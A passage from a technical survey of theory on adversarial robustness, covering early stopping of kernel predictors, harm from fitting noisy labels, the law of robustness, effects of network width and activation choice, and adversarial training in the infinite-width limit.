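To extend this to an adversary, the proof splits the adversarial risk into the clean error and how much the predictor varies within a ball of radius r. Stopping at t\* keeps the predictor's expected Sobolev norm bounded, and a function with a bounded norm changes by only about r on average over a distance r. The resulting bound matches the best possible rate. In the example, r² stays below the clean error of 0.0066 until r reaches about 0.08, so attacks smaller than that hardly matter.

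The same stopping time t\* works for every radius, because its formula does not contain r. Computing t\* requires s, which nobody knows in practice. Hou and colleagues also give a method that adapts to an unknown s, but it uses kernel ridge regression with extra filtering instead of early stopping, and its guarantee is worse by a factor of (log n)⁵. At n = 10,000 this factor is about 66,000, so the bound is useless at that size.

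The theorem also requires s > d/2, because rougher functions can be unbounded. For an image with 784 pixels, the target would need more than 392 derivatives, which is a strong assumption about any real classification task.

To extend the result to real networks, Hou and colleagues quote a bound on the gap between the network and the kernel predictor that holds at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region. The bound shrinks slowly with the width m, at a rate of m^(−1/12)·√(log m), whereas the similar theorem of Chen and colleagues gives no rate. If the constants are 1, the bound falls to 0.01 only at a width of about 3 × 10³⁵.

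### Fitting the noise

If training never stops, f_t converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which equals f\*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ at every training input xᵢ. Where the noise is large, the interpolant must rise or fall sharply to match the label and then return. An adversary can exploit this by moving a new input x to the training input within reach that has the largest noise.

The number of training inputs within a distance r of x is of order n·r^d. The largest of k normally distributed noise values is about σ√(2 log k), so the squared error is of order σ² log k. Hou and colleagues prove that if the noise is normal and n·r^d goes to infinity, the adversarial risk of the interpolant is at least of order log(n·r^d). The risk grows without limit, but slowly. With 100 training inputs within distance r, the largest noise value is typically about 2.5σ, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9σ.

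In the example with d = 5 and n = 10,000, a ball of radius 0.2 that lies inside the cube contains about 17 training inputs. The largest of their noise values is typically about 1.8σ, which gives a squared error of about 3 for σ = 1. The rate gives a squared error of about 0.05 for the predictor stopped at t\*.

The bound is weaker than this estimate because its proof allows the target to take any value between −C and C within the ball. The bound is therefore nearly trivial until the noise values in the ball span a range wider than 2C. With C = 1 and σ = 0.3, this requires more than a thousand training inputs in one ball.

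Hou and colleagues extend the bound from infinite training time to every t above n^(6/d+1), which is about 6 × 10⁸ in the example, or four million times t\*. This time is long because the smallest eigenvalue of K(X,X) is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs, and training must separate even those two. That distance is typically about n^(−2/d), which suggests a time of about n^(2/d+1), or 4 × 10⁵. The larger exponent covers rare training sets in which two inputs lie much closer together. One step of the proof also omits a factor of one over the smallest eigenvalue, which seems repairable for d = 5 but could matter in one or two dimensions.

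The theorems do not cover the long period between t\* and 6 × 10⁸, so they don't show when robustness begins to fall.

Earlier work found that the minimum-norm interpolant can also fail on clean inputs when d is fixed and the labels are noisy. One known remedy adds a very narrow second kernel to the NTK. The predictor then follows a smooth function almost everywhere, with thin spikes that fit the noisy labels, and its clean error goes to zero. In the example, the spikes are about 0.004 wide and fill less than a millionth of the cube, so a clean test input almost never lands in one. An adversary can still move an input into a spike, and Hou and colleagues prove the same logarithmic lower bound for this predictor.

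### Measured risk over training time

Hou and colleagues computed the exact kernel predictor over time on three regression tasks:

- a sine curve in one dimension, with noise of standard deviation 0.3
- a sine of the average coordinate in five dimensions, with the same noise
- a standard medical data set that uses ten measurements to predict the progression of diabetes

The radii were 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the risk first fell and then rose, as expected if early stopping helps. The late rise was steep in the one-dimensional task, while in the other two tasks the risk levelled off above its minimum.

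The one-dimensional result is a fair test of the theorem, because an interval of radius 0.05 contains about 40 of 400 training inputs. The five-dimensional result is not a fair test, because the adversary can almost never reach a noisy label. Even with 400 examples, the largest sample size mentioned, fewer than one in a thousand balls of radius 0.05 contains a training input. The risk also rises at r = 0, where there is no adversary, so ordinary overfitting probably explains most of the rise in five dimensions.

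They also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons on 10 noisy points in one dimension. When stopped early, the network followed the target smoothly. By the end of training, it had sharp peaks at the noisy points, and its adversarial loss had risen again.

They tried randomized smoothing as a possible defence. This method evaluates the predictor at many randomly shifted copies of the input, discards the extreme outputs and combines the rest. With shifts of standard deviation 0.1, it kept the risk stable in one dimension even after a million time units, but it worked poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data. A likely reason is that shifts of this size cover dozens of training inputs when there is one dimension but only about one input when there are five, so there is little noise to average out.

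### Any predictor that fits the labels

The argument about reaching a noisy training input does not depend on the kernel. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) derived the best adversarial risk that any interpolating method can guarantee. They take an optimal smooth predictor and change its values only at the training inputs, which leaves the clean error unchanged but increases the adversarial risk.

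This added worst-case risk depends on n·r^d. When n·r^d is small, the added risk is about n·r^d, which is roughly the chance that at least one training input lies within distance r of the test input. Around n·r^d = 1, it becomes a constant that no longer shrinks with more data. When n·r^d is well above log n, it grows as log(n·r^d), and a predictor that always outputs zero has a lower worst-case risk.

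The same harm arises if the predictor comes within a constant multiple of σ of every label, even if it doesn't fit the labels exactly. The harm disappears if the predictor may miss each label by a large enough multiple of σ√(log n). Such a predictor does not need to fit the noise at all, because the largest noise value among n examples is about σ√(2 log n).

More data can therefore make an interpolating predictor less robust. In a one-dimensional simulation with r = 0.1, Peng and Yang increased the sample size from 80 to 300. The adversarial risk of an ordinary local regression fell from 0.19 to 0.12, but the risk of a version that fits every label exactly rose from 1.2 to 2.2.

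They found a similar effect in a network with three hidden layers, trained on 300 examples to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the clean error rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68, while the adversarial error at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3.0. The clean error was lowest at epoch 30 and the adversarial error at epoch 20. This difference is compatible with the theorem of Hou and colleagues, in which one stopping time is optimal for all radii, because the theorem ignores constant factors. The adversarial error rose less when the network used all seven input variables instead of two.

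### Small perturbations of images

The logarithmic bound is informative only when r is above about n^(−1/d). This threshold is about 0.16 for d = 5 and n = 10,000, and 0.99 for d = 784 and n = 50,000, which is roughly the size of MNIST.

Even 0.99 is too low in practice, because the formula leaves out constants that depend on d. If 50,000 inputs are spread evenly over the 784-dimensional cube, a new input is typically about 10.5 away from the nearest one in ℓ2, hardly closer than the average distance of 11.4 between two inputs. In ℓ∞ the nearest one is about 0.88 away. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same gray image, so no classifier could be robust.

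These theorems therefore predict that fitting noisy labels does almost no harm by itself under the small perturbations used in attacks on images. But they don't show that exact fitting is safe, because Peng and Yang describe the best possible interpolating predictor, whose spikes can be arbitrarily thin, and a kernel predictor or a network may do much worse. Their conclusion that interpolating networks cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture, holds for convergence rates at a fixed dimension but is weak evidence about images.

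Real images also cluster much more than uniform inputs do. This clustering makes nearby training images more likely, but it violates the assumption that inputs fill the cube.

The same problem arises in classification, where the noise is wrong labels. The logarithmic growth disappears because a label of ±1 can only be wrong by a fixed amount, but a single mislabelled training input within the attack radius is enough to change the predicted class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that with enough training data, every classifier that fits randomly flipped labels can be attacked on at least a quarter of inputs. They estimate that this requires about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2.

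Yet experiments show the effect with 50,000. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found that networks trained to zero error on MNIST became easier to attack as the share of wrong labels grew. Paleka and Sanyal show that no argument about interpolation alone can close this gap, because for some data a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels (in d) and still be robust almost everywhere. They suspect that the way networks fit wrong labels makes the damage spread much further than necessary.

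Wrong labels are probably not the main reason image classifiers are fragile. Sanyal and colleagues note that removing them does not make a network robust. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, until the networks fitted them all. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on the original labels, while the same share of random errors reduced robustness more. Annotators seem to mislabel mostly unusual images, which few test images resemble.

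### More dimensions than examples

Fitting noise can also harm robustness when no training input is close enough for an attack to reach. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for benign overfitting when d is much larger than n. In benign overfitting, a predictor fits noisy labels exactly and its clean error still goes to zero.

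Linear regression shows how this works. Suppose the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and each has squared length L. To fit the noise ξᵢ at xᵢ without disturbing the other labels, the weight vector needs an extra component ξᵢxᵢ/L, which has length |ξᵢ|/√L. These n components are also nearly at right angles, so their combined length is about σ√(n/L), where σ is the typical size of the noise. A new clean input is almost perpendicular to all of them, so its prediction barely changes. But an adversary who moves the input by r along the combined vector changes the prediction by rσ√(n/L). This change reaches σ when r is 1/√n of the input's length √L, which is less than half a per cent for n = 50,000.

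Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true weight vector. Its norm is therefore at most that of the true vector, so it is robust whenever the target is. This means the fragility comes from the noise rather than from interpolation itself.

Hao and Zhang extend the result to the linearized version of a two-layer ReLU network, under these main conditions:

- The width m grows faster than d².
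- The input dimension d grows faster than the sample size n.
- The total variance of the inputs, which plays the role of L, lies well above n^(3/4) but well below n, and most of it is spread thinly over many directions.

The clean error then goes to zero while the adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed radius. The weights start at ordinary random values, but the output has an extra factor of 1/√d. This keeps the slope of the initial output at about 0.7, so the initial output cannot cause the divergence.

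The theorem describes an extreme limit. In Hao and Zhang's example, d = n², m = e^n and L is about n^(4/5). With n = 50,000 and constants set to 1, the inputs have 2.5 billion coordinates and the adversarial risk is at least about 9σ²r². The bound on the clean error contains a term σ²/n^(1/8), which doesn't fall to 0.1σ² until n reaches 100 million. MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't meet the theorem's conditions because they have far more training images than pixels per image.

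The theorem also assumes that the target is a linearized network close to the same random starting weights. Hou and colleagues object that such assumptions effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model. The objection seems fair, although the linear mechanism may still be partly at work in real networks.

Regularization helps less when the dimension d grows with n than when d is fixed. For linear regression, Hao and Zhang prove that under some further conditions on the data, any ridge penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the clean error converge more slowly. Early stopping has a similar effect to a ridge penalty, and in the fixed-dimension setting of Hou and colleagues it achieves the best rate for both adversarial risk and clean error. They leave open what happens when d grows with n. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*,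 show that in that case, for certain kernels, early stopping can fail to improve even the clean error.

The theorems of Hou and colleagues and of Hao and Zhang assume squared loss and training on clean inputs. Adversarial training has its own stopping problem, called robust overfitting.

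## How width, depth and initial scale change robustness

Fitting noisy labels makes a predictor easier to attack, especially for small networks, because they cannot fit noise smoothly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting n noisy examples smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, although about n parameters are usually enough to fit them at all. This suggests that larger networks are more robust, but several later papers conclude the opposite. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers measure different things.

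### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is its steepest slope anywhere, so moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most L·s. Bubeck and Sellke consider inputs of length about one, labels between −1 and 1 with noise variance σ², and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. If a function in the family has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

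L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. If the constants are 1, a network with 470,000 parameters that fits every label exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10σ.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which holds, for example, when inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A function with Lipschitz constant L then stays within about L/√d of its average at nearly all inputs. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. At least one of these values is 1 or more away from the function's average, so a fixed function takes that value at a random input with probability only about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n examples have that label, so the function fits them all with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of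 them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough. Their example is a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training input.

Isoperimetry also limits how useful a smooth fit can be on new inputs. With L = 1 and d = 784, the output stays within about 0.1 of its average on nearly all new inputs, so a function that fits every training label is practically constant elsewhere. The theorem also covers data that form several clusters. A smooth function can take a different value on each cluster, so it can classify new inputs well if the clusters largely determine the class.

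The law therefore relates training error to the Lipschitz constant L, and Bubeck and Sellke call the connection with robust test error a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes a small step toward solving it. Noise with variance σ² keeps the robust squared loss on new inputs at σ² or more, while the robust training loss of an exact fit is at most L²r², where r is the perturbation radius. With σ² = 0.25, L = 1 and r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. A smoother fit has a smaller L, which lowers the upper bound on training loss but not the lower bound on test loss.

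Bubeck and Sellke compare their law of robustness with an earlier experiment on MNIST, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. They predict that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters, but only after replacing the input dimension of 784 pixels with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. They describe the comparison as highly speculative. By the same reasoning, robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters.

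Later work has relaxed most of the assumptions:

- The original proof limits the size of the weights, and some three-layer networks with unlimited weights break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks obey it whatever their weights, up to a logarithm. Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the strength of every kink.
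- *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to some inputs with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the family of functions.
- For arbitrary bounded inputs, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound of √(n/p), and a bound of n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is only 1.01.
- A classifier's Lipschitz constant can be misleading, since multiplying the output by 10 makes it ten times as steep and changes no prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with the average distance to the decision boundary and again find that a robust fit of noisy labels takes about nd parameters.

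The law depends on the total number of parameters, which can come from depth instead of width. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that a network narrower than d can robustly fit any n training points, at a radius that does not shrink with n, if its width grows as log n. The network has to be deep, and the paper proves only that it exists.

### Why the activation function matters

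Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may still find a rough one. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, examined this for two models trained on clean data until they fit every label. The first is a random-feature model, in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the output weights. The second is the NTK model, a linearized two-layer network in which training adjusts the hidden weights. Its mirrored initialization makes its output start at zero, as the random-feature model's does.

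Here, the sensitivity at a new input means the length of the gradient at that input times the length of the input. If the sensitivity is 1, moving the input by 1% of its length changes the output by at most about 0.01. A model counts as robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as d and n grow.

The random-feature model is not robust in this sense if the labels contain noise and the activation function has a nonzero average slope over standard normal inputs. Its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) for any width m well above n and d, provided n is well below d^1.5. With constants set to 1, this bound is only 10 at a million examples. The steps of the proof give a stronger bound of order d/√n when n is at least d, which is 100 for n = d = 10,000 with the same constants.

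However, if the NTK model's activation function is even, meaning that φ(−s) = φ(s), its sensitivity is at most √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, once p exceeds about nd. This upper bound matches the law's lower bound.

Bombari and colleagues trace the difference to what they call the interaction matrix, which combines the slopes of the features at the new input with the features of the training inputs. In the random-feature model, its size is proportional to the square of the activation's average slope. One can see why by expanding the kernel in powers of u, the cosine of the angle between two inputs:

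K = c₀ + c₁u + c₂u² + …

In both models, c₁ is proportional to the squared average slope of φ. If c₁ is positive, the model fits part of the noise with a linear function, which has the same slope at every input. An adversary can therefore exploit the fitted noise far from the noisy examples, as in the linear regression that Hao and Zhang's theorem builds on. Adding neurons only brings the kernel closer to its infinite-width limit, which still has the linear term.

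The quadratic term reduces robustness much less than the linear term. Its slope at a new input contains an extra factor u for each training input, and u is only about 1/√d when the new input and the training input are unrelated. An even activation has an average slope of zero, so the linear term vanishes and the kernel starts with the quadratic one.

Bombari and colleagues compared the activations tanh, which has a positive average slope, and s², which is even. On 400 to 1,600 random inputs with 1,000 coordinates, as the width grew, the sensitivity of both models levelled off with tanh but kept falling with s². In the NTK model, the tanh plateau was about ten times as high as the s² values. The same difference appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. ReLU has an average slope of 1/2, so it belongs with tanh here, although the theorem for random features assumes a smoother function.

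The even activations that provide this robustness also force the kernel predictor to satisfy f(x) = f(−x), so it cannot learn any linear part of the target. The theorem also assumes that the width is at most of order d, so it guarantees bounded sensitivity only when n is no larger than about d. MNIST is well outside this range, with 77 training images per pixel. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, bounded sensitivity makes the predictor almost constant on new inputs, for the reason given above. The theorem therefore shows that lazy training can reach the law's bound, but it is weak evidence that such a model would be a good robust classifier.

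*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarially trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 both reach their best robust accuracy when the activation function's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10.

### Width and depth in an average-case measure

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, use random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. They draw a point uniformly from the ℓ2 ball of radius r around an input, approximate the resulting change in output to first order, and average its size over inputs and starting weights. They call this average perturbation stability, although a larger value means a less stable network.

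A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so for an image with 784 pixels, an adversary changes a nearly linear output about 35 times as much as a random perturbation of the same radius does. This factor depends only on the input dimension d. On a given data set, the measure is therefore proportional to the average gradient length, and it ranks networks in the same order as an average over small ℓ2 attacks would. The measure also does not account for how far the output is from the decision boundary, which is a more serious limitation.

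For a lazily trained ReLU network with H layers, one output and the NTK initialization, Zhu and colleagues bound the measure, divided by r, by a constant times

√(H³m) · exp(−m/H³) + 1.

With the constant set to 1, the bound takes these values:

| Layers | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 290 | 370 | 1.1 |

As the width m grows, the bound rises, then falls, then levels off. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a change from under-parameterized to over-parameterized networks, but that reading is doubtful because the formula does not contain the sample size n. The first term peaks at m = H³/2 regardless of the number of training examples.

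In experiments on MNIST, fully connected networks with widths from 16 to 16,384 showed a rise and then a fall as width increased, at every depth from 2 to 10 layers. But for two layers, the formula puts the peak at a width of 4 neurons, below the smallest width tested. Either the constants omitted from the formula are large or the measured peak has another cause.

The effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialized. He initialization gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. LeCun initialization uses half that variance, so each ReLU layer halves the signal's squared size. NTK initialization matches He initialization except in the first and last layers.

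Under He and NTK initialization, the bound grows with depth H, but only while H³ is comparable to the width m or larger. At m = 10,000, going from 5 to 10 layers makes almost no difference. LeCun initialization multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(H−2), which is 1/16 for 10 layers. In the experiments, the measure rose with depth under He initialization and fell under LeCun initialization, as predicted.

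But LeCun initialization also makes the initial output of a 10-layer network 16 times smaller, and at the start an adversary needs as large a step as before to change the output's sign. Zhu and colleagues warn that the shrinking signal makes such networks hard to train, so this is hardly a reason to use deep networks with small weights.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, with starting weights of size 1/m^c for some c of at least 1.5. The bound on the measure falls steadily with width, roughly as m^(−1.5) for c = 2 and a fixed sample size. (They give m^(−2.5), which leaves out the larger of two terms.) On MNIST, the measure was much lower for these networks than for lazily trained ones, and it fell with width. However, the theorem covers only early training, when an output that started near zero may still be small, and a lower slope helps against an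 adversary only if the output has not shrunk along with it.

### Wider networks under adversarial training

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured robust accuracy directly in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*. A robust prediction must be both correct and stable, so they also measured stability alone, as the share of test images whose prediction stays the same under a PGD attack. They too call this perturbation stability, but by their definition a higher value is better.

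The experiments used 34-layer WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes the clean loss plus λ times the extra loss caused by the perturbation. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. The attack could change each input coordinate by up to 8/255.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Unchanged predictions | Robust accuracy |
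|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but less stable predictions. Increasing the width factor from 1 to 5 still raised robust accuracy by almost seven points, because clean accuracy rose much more than stability fell. The drop of 0.3 points from factor 5 to 10 is within the variation between runs. In the last three rows, which use the best λ for each width, robust accuracy rises with width. Wider networks therefore help, with diminishing returns, provided that λ grows with the width. Earlier work had tuned λ on small networks and reused it on large ones.

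Tuning λ separately for wide networks takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues found that they could instead hold the ratio of the two losses at the value that worked best in a narrow network. At width factor 10, this method reached 56.5% robust accuracy and took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for a full search. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, the network's robust accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same size.

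Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They use the NTK to prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH) in a lazily trained network, and conclude that width makes predictions less stable. But an upper bound that grows with width does not show that the gradient grows. In the two-layer random network discussed earlier, the gradient has a length of about √(d/2) at every width, and the bound of Zhu and colleagues levels off. In the kernel limit, the trained function no longer depends on the width m, so its gradient cannot keep growing. The two theories are compatible because both give upper bounds, one looser than the other.

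Wu and colleagues estimated the steepest slope near the training images and found that it was larger in wider networks throughout adversarial training. A likely cause is that narrow networks fit the data less well. Wu and colleagues point out that a network that always gives the same answer has perfectly stable predictions, and that learning to tell classes apart reduces that stability.

### When extra width hurts

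*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) finds that more neurons can lower robustness even when training uses the correct adversary. The paper studies random-feature regression in the limit where the width m, sample size n and input dimension d grow in proportion, and derives an exact formula for the robust error on new inputs. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a linear function of the inputs, with a slope of 1, plus noise. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, gradient descent closely matched the formula.

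Without an adversary, the error peaks when the width m equals n and is lowest at infinite width. With three examples per dimension, no noise and a perturbation radius r of up to 0.5, the best width is finite but above n. In some settings with many more examples per dimension, the best width is below n. At r = 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every width than a predictor that always outputs zero.

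That last result is less bad than it sounds, because at this radius even a model that learned the target exactly would have a higher robust error than one that always predicts zero. A perturbation of length 1 can change the true linear function's output by 1, which is as large as its typical value. If the noise variance is 0.5, the true function has a robust squared error of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for the zero predictor.

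These findings are consistent with the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model may do better by fitting the data less closely, in which case a small model can also be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a way around their law.

Under adversarial training, extra width often raises the robust error in random-feature regression, but Wu and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy in WideResNets. Both papers test trained models on new inputs under attack, so the choice of robustness measure cannot explain the conflict. But the models and tasks are very different. Random-feature models never adjust their hidden weights, and the target in the theory is linear. Random-feature theory is therefore a poor guide to how wide a practical network should be.

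Dohmatob and Bietti find a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness even with unlimited data and no noise. They divide the test error by the error of the zero predictor, and the average squared slope by that of the quadratic target. For a fully trained two-layer network of width m, these two ratios add up to 1. The network learns the m strongest directions of the target and has the slope of the part it has learned, so a lower slope than the target's comes with a matching increase in error. The ratios also add up to 1 in random-feature models when m is much larger than the input dimension d, and in the NTK model without the initial output when the target weights all directions equally.

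For other targets, the training regime matters. Suppose the target depends equally on a tenth of the input directions and m = d/10. By their formulas, the fully trained network learns the target perfectly and matches its slope exactly. The NTK model has 82% of the zero predictor's error and 6% of the target's squared slope. It has learned very little, though it looks far more robust if judged by slope alone.

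### Model size in recent experiments

Larger models have mostly done better in recent measurements. Von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance to the decision boundary increased with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as did test accuracy. In *Concave Certificates* (2026), small convolutional networks were trained adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images, and the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth, whereas many theoretical bounds on that gap grow quickly with network size. The experiment covers only a narrow range of sizes, from two to six layers.

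*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This figure is an average over random noise, masks and unusual versions of images, so it provides little evidence about gradient-based attacks. The models also differ in their training data.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to 238 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10. The laws give the best model size and amount of data for each computing budget. The previous record run had used too large a model for its budget, and the new settings matched its robustness with 20% less computation.

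## Adversarial training in the infinite-width limit

The kernel formula for a wide network's output at time t holds only for training on clean data. In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) derive a similar formula for adversarial training by changing the attack. They use it to explain robust overfitting, the loss of robust test accuracy during long adversarial training. They also use it to compute infinitely wide networks, whose robust accuracy can be compared with that of finite networks.

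### An attack without a boundary

A PGD attack must stay inside the perturbation ball, and the edge of the ball is awkward to handle in a differential equation, so Fu and Wang drop this constraint. Their attacker starts at the training input xᵢ and follows the gradient of the loss for a fixed search time S. Its speed ηᵢ(t) can vary with the example and the training time t, and a higher speed makes the attack stronger.

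With squared loss, this attack has a simple effect on the linearized network. Let uᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on the clean input, and let Gᵢ be the squared length of the initial network's slope with respect to the input at xᵢ. Fu and Wang let the attacker use this initial slope throughout training. The error then grows along the attacker's path in proportion to itself, and by the end of the search it is

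ωᵢ(t) · uᵢ, where ωᵢ(t) = exp(ηᵢ(t) · Gᵢ · S).

The multiplier ωᵢ is never below 1. If ηᵢGᵢS = 1.1, for example, the attack triples the error. Training then follows the clean-data equation with these larger errors in place of the clean ones:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · ωᵢ(t) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The attack therefore does nothing except give each example its own learning rate. The solution has the same form as before,

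f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) · K(X,X)⁻¹ · [I − exp(−K(X,X) · Ω(t))] · (Y − f₀(X)),

where Ω(t) is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of ωᵢ over the training time so far. Without an attack every entry equals t, which gives the clean formula at learning rate 1.

This solution is exact only if the ratios between the multipliers stay constant during training. The proof multiplies matrix exponentials by adding their exponents, which is valid only when the matrices commute. Attack speeds that are constant over time meet this condition.

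### Why the effect fades

In the equation above, training only adds multiples of the n functions K(x, xᵢ) to f₀. If K(X,X) is invertible, exactly one combination of them fits all the labels. The multipliers change how fast each error shrinks, but since none is below 1, all the errors go to zero. Adversarial training therefore ends at the same predictor as clean training.

Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting. In their account, the robustness gained early in training comes from the unequal entries of Ω(t), and it disappears once the network has fitted every label. Early stopping helps because it preserves the differences between those entries.

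They derive the result for small perturbations and suggest that it might not hold for strong attacks, because some entries of Ω(t) could then outgrow others without limit. This exception seems mistaken. If one entry grows as t and another as t², their ratio goes to zero, but both still go to infinity, so the exponential term still vanishes.

In theory, adversarial training has even less effect on infinitely wide ReLU networks. Half of the neurons are active at any input, so Gᵢ converges to the same value for every example. If the attack speed is also the same for every example, all the multipliers are equal, and adversarial training passes through the same predictors as clean training, only faster. Stopping clean training earlier would give the same robustness. With mirrored initialization, f₀ is zero everywhere, so every Gᵢ is zero and the attack has no effect.

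### Conditions behind the approximation

The theorem that links the real network to the linearized one assumes a twice-differentiable activation function with bounded slope and curvature, which excludes ReLU. It also requires that the gradient of the loss not change too abruptly, that the attack speeds vary smoothly, and that the loss gradients accumulated during search and training stay bounded. The theorem gives no rate in the width m. It holds for one fixed input at a time and up to a fixed training time, so it does not cover a whole perturbation ball or the limit of infinite training time, where the degeneration is complete.

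The most important condition is that the input dimension d goes to infinity before the hidden widths do. Inputs then have a length of about √d, while the slope of f₀ stays bounded. A perturbation of fixed length can change f₀ noticeably, but it hardly changes the kernel values between inputs. The training equation can therefore use K(x, xᵢ) at the clean input, and the attacker can use the slope of f₀.

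This approximation is reasonable for a single CIFAR-10 image, because changing every coordinate by 8/255 moves the image by only 1.7 in ℓ2, while an image whose pixels all equal 0.5 has a length of about 28. But the slope of the learned part sums contributions from all n examples, and the theorem keeps n fixed while d grows, whereas CIFAR-10 has far more images than coordinates. The learned slope, which the theory sets to zero, probably matters most on CIFAR-10.

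*On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* shows that the outcome of training against an ordinary attack of fixed ℓ2 radius depends heavily on the ratio of d to n, for nearly linear two-layer networks and labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. When d is much larger than n, adversarial training stays close to the path of clean training, and the robust training loss goes to zero. The fitted function has a slope of only about √(n/d) times the typical label size, so the attack barely changes the training loss. In a simulation with n = 20 and d = 1,000, the slope is about 0.14 times the typical label size, and the training curves for perturbation radii of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 coincide. But the resulting predictor is useless, since its adversarial risk on new inputs approaches that of always predicting zero.

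When n is much larger than d², the same kind of network cannot fit the noise, and adversarial training reaches the lowest adversarial risk. This solution differs from the one found by clean training and has a higher clean error, so the effect of the attack persists however long training runs. CIFAR-10 falls between the two cases, because a kernel predictor can fit all its labels but the perturbations are large enough to matter.

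### Flat spots at the training inputs

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, explain robust overfitting differently. They keep the perturbation ball and minimize the robust squared loss on the training set plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the kernel norm.

For a small radius r, the worst squared error around xᵢ is approximately

(|uᵢ| + r · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖)².

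A sufficiently rich kernel can make both terms zero by fitting every label and being flat at every training input. Once the errors are close to zero, training still has to trade r² times the average squared slope at the training inputs against λ‖f‖². The ratio λ/r² decides the outcome:

- If λ is much larger than r² (but still much smaller than r), the solution approaches the clean minimum-norm interpolant.
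- If λ is much smaller than r², the part of the solution that the training values and slopes determine becomes flat at every training input.
- If λ is of the order of r², the solution lies in between.

Zhang and Li prove these limits for a fixed data set as r and λ go to zero. They conjecture that an even smaller λ also forces higher derivatives to zero at the training inputs.

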